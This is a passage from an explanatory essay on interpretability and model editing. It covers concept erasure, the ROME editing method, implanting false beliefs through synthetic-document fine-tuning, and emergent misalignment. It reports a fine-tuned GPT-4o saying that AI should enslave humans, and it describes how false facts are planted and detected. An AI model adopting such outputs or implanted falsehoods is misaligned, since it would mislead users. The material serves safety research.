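which is 1 for every puzzle and 0 for every recall question. Erasure can therefore defeat a linear probe without preventing the model from using the concept.

To test how much language models rely on parts of speech, the LEACE researchers erased information about them from the input to every layer. They fitted the eraser one layer at a time, because each erasure changes what later layers receive. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, the prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing random directions left it at 0.69, while an older erasure method raised it to 3.24. Much of the older method's damage was therefore unnecessary for erasing parts of speech, so a researcher who used only that method would have overestimated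 how much the model relied on them.

LEACE can cause extra damage too. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the error rose to 3.57 bits, higher than the 2.66 bits for guessing from word frequencies alone. Losing grammatical categories shouldn't make predictions worse than ignoring context, so the erased activations probably disrupted later layers.

A second experiment erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. The accuracy of a profession classifier trained on the original representations fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between how often it correctly predicted women's and men's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers trained a new classifier on the erased representations, the gap was 0.158. One possible reason is that making the average representations of women and men equal across all the biographies doesn't ensure that they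 are equal within a profession such as nursing.

A direction for reasoning problems may partly track numerals, so if performance drops after the direction is erased, the model might have lost information about numerals rather than the concept.

### Writing a new fact into the weights

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced rank-one model editing (ROME), an early method that newer ones build on. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. They added noise to the embeddings of a subject such as "the Space Needle", which made the model less likely to answer "Seattle", then restored one internal activation at a time to see which brought the answer back. Restoring middle-layer activations at the subject's last token had a strong effect, mostly through the feed-forward networks.

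ROME treats the second matrix W of such a network as a memory. A vector k that stands for the subject goes in, and a vector v that carries facts about it comes out. (These keys and values are separate from those in attention heads.) To change a fact, ROME chooses a new output v* for the subject's key k* and sets

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, shows which directions are common among keys. Dividing by it makes the edit smaller along those directions, where a change would disturb more facts.

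A two-by-two example shows the calculation. Let W be [1 0; 0 1], C be [4 0; 0 1] and k* be (1, 1). The current output is (1, 1), and suppose the new fact requires (1, 3.5):

1. C⁻¹k* is (0.25, 1), and its dot product with k* is 1.25.
2. The missing part of the output is (0, 2.5), so Λ is (0, 2.5) / 1.25 = (0, 2).
3. The update is [0 0; 0.5 2], which gives Ŵ = [1 0; 0.5 3].

The new matrix turns (1, 1) into (1, 3.5), as intended. It also changes the output for the key (1, 0) by 0.5 and the output for (0, 1) by 2. The edit disturbs the first component less because it is the common one. The output for the key (4, −1) doesn't change, because the key's dot product with (0.25, 1) is zero.

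The update is called "rank-one" because each of its rows is a multiple of the same vector. This leaves a recognisable trace, which *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses to identify the edited layer.

On a standard set of 10,000 facts, ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% before editing. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the tracing results were almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit. ROME's success is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that the edited layers store the facts. An edit can work by overriding a fact after the layers where the model normally recalls it, or by adding a new route to the answer. Likewise, a successful edit to "reason" would not establish where the model had represented it.

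ROME doesn't depend on attention, since any linear map can serve as this kind of memory. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies it to Mamba.

### Does the edit reach related facts?

If the Space Needle were in Paris, visitors would pay in euros and Seattle would lack a landmark. An edit that changes only what the model says about its location changes a response, not the model's understanding of the building. Meng and colleagues note that ROME's edits also work in only one direction, so changing what a model recalls about a subject doesn't change what it recalls in reverse.

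In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Cohen and colleagues tested whether editing one fact in a model also changes the facts that follow from it. For example, if an edit gives someone a new sibling, the model's answer about who their parents' children are should change too. Existing editing methods often failed to make such related changes consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

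*CounterMoral* (2026) also applies ROME to moral judgements, in GPT-2 XL and in a smaller experiment with Llama 2 7B. It uses the last token of a phrase describing an action as the key, which treats a moral judgement as a fact about that action. An edit that made a model approve of breaking a promise might not make it approve of breaking a contract, or change the reasons it gives for keeping either. Changing how a model approaches moral problems would require those wider effects.

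### Facts that a model will defend

Fine-tuning on many documents can produce broader changes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic news articles, textbooks, academic papers and other documents about a false fact, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. They compared this method, synthetic document fine-tuning, with the most convincing of 20 prompts and with AlphaEdit, a more recent weight-editing method.

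To see whether the model used the false fact, they gave it related tasks that didn't state the fact, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and document training both affected these answers, but AlphaEdit mostly didn't. The methods differed more when another model argued against the false fact over four turns. The prompted model often gave it up, while the document-trained model usually defended it. Longer reasoning made little difference in a test on Qwen3 32B.

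Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 facts, from invented recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and found that the outcome depended on how plausible the fact was. The model trained on the gravity claim used it to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. Both the false law and the correct one were evidently available to the model, and the task affected which one it used.

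A standard truth probe didn't predict whether an implanted belief would last. It classified many implanted facts as true after either prompting or document training, even though the prompted beliefs collapsed under pressure.

A stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B looked for any linear direction separating implanted falsehoods from true statements across many topics. It detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all the invented events set after the model's training data ended and three of the five set earlier. Those falsehoods had become hard to distinguish from knowledge the model acquired normally. Detecting the rest doesn't prove that the model treats them as false, because the test may have picked up on quirks of the synthetic documents, such as more words expressing surprise.

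Training can also make a model more willing to accept facts in its prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model on documents while supplying the fact each document assumed. This worked better than prompting the original model, but sustained argument dislodged the model's beliefs more easily than beliefs from training on a single fact. A fact therefore seems harder to dislodge when it is stored in the weights than when the model is told to assume it.

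The more persistent method also has side effects. Slocum and colleagues added the ordinary web pages because the model otherwise brought up the implanted fact in answers to unrelated questions. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that mixing in unrelated text reduced the traces of an implanted fact in the activations, but also affected how well the model adopted the fact.

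These experiments concern isolated facts. Slocum and colleagues note that they didn't test connected systems of belief or beliefs about values, either of which would be closer to a concept such as "reason".

### Narrow training with broad effects

Further training can change a model's general behaviour even when the data cover only one task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original model gave none.

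In a control, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Training on these examples didn't produce the same broad change, although the code in them was still insecure. The result therefore depended on the situation in which the assistant supplied the code, and not only on the code's flaws. This is evidence that a model can learn a general disposition from the apparent purpose of its training examples.

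A simple calculation shows how training on one task can affect another. Suppose a model's tendency to write bad code is a + 3c and its tendency to give bad advice is b + 3c, where c is a shared trait and all three numbers start at zero. We train only on code, minimising

(a + 3c − 1)²

Each step of gradient descent changes c three times as much as a, so training ends with a = 0.1 and c = 0.3. The tendency to write bad code is now 1, as intended, but the tendency to give bad advice has risen to 0.9. Training could have reached the same result on code by changing only a, but the loss doesn't penalize changes to the advice.

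OpenAI researchers found evidence of such a shared trait in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used an SAE to compare activations before and after fine-tuning, and identified a "toxic persona" feature that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned model reduced them, which is causal evidence that the feature affects the behaviour. Further training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour largely reversed the misalignment.

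Lu, Gallagher and colleagues studied a broader range of characters in *The Assistant Axis* (2026). They recorded activations from several models playing different roles, and found that the main direction of variation tracked how close a role was to the usual helpful assistant. Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to identify as someone else, and steering further often produced a mystical, theatrical style. The axis also existed in base models, where it favoured helpful human roles such as consultants and coaches. Post-training therefore appears to build the assistant partly from characters the model learned from text.

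Models can also drift along this axis without any steering. Lu and colleagues found that conversations about the model's own workings, or with emotionally vulnerable users, tended to move it away from the assistant end. To prevent this, they restricted activations to a fixed range along the axis, which made the models' behaviour more stable. Unlike adding a constant vector, this changes an activation only when it falls outside the range.

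### Could training move only one framing?

A model's character can affect how it frames a problem. A model that has drifted towards a mystical role might treat a question about its own processing as spiritual rather than technical. But the experiments above mostly evaluated what the models said, so they provide only indirect evidence about which facts the models treated as relevant or which methods they chose. The earlier experiment with training on written reflections provides more direct evidence.

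The architecture stayed the same in all these cases, so it doesn't stop a learned disposition from changing. Changing one disposition without affecting others is harder, because different behaviours share directions and training can use whichever shared part lowers the loss. Further training may also move the directions, as Nabi's comparison of two versions of Qwen suggests. Lee and colleagues point out that interpretability researchers, unlike physicists, study something that changes whenever developers release a new model. A vector that isolates one framing in today's model may not isolate it in the next.

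An experimenter could test this with the lifeboat problem by training one copy of a model on answers to similar problems that begin with each person's claim to a place, and another copy on answers that begin with loading times. Both sets of answers should reach the same final plans and have similar lengths, so that the copies don't just learn different conclusions or different levels of verbosity. If training changed the framing, the first copy's plan for a new ferry should depend less on loading speed than the second's. Both copies would then plan how to load crates onto a lorry. If the first copy's answer began with which crate deserved a place, training would have changed more than how it frames problems about people.
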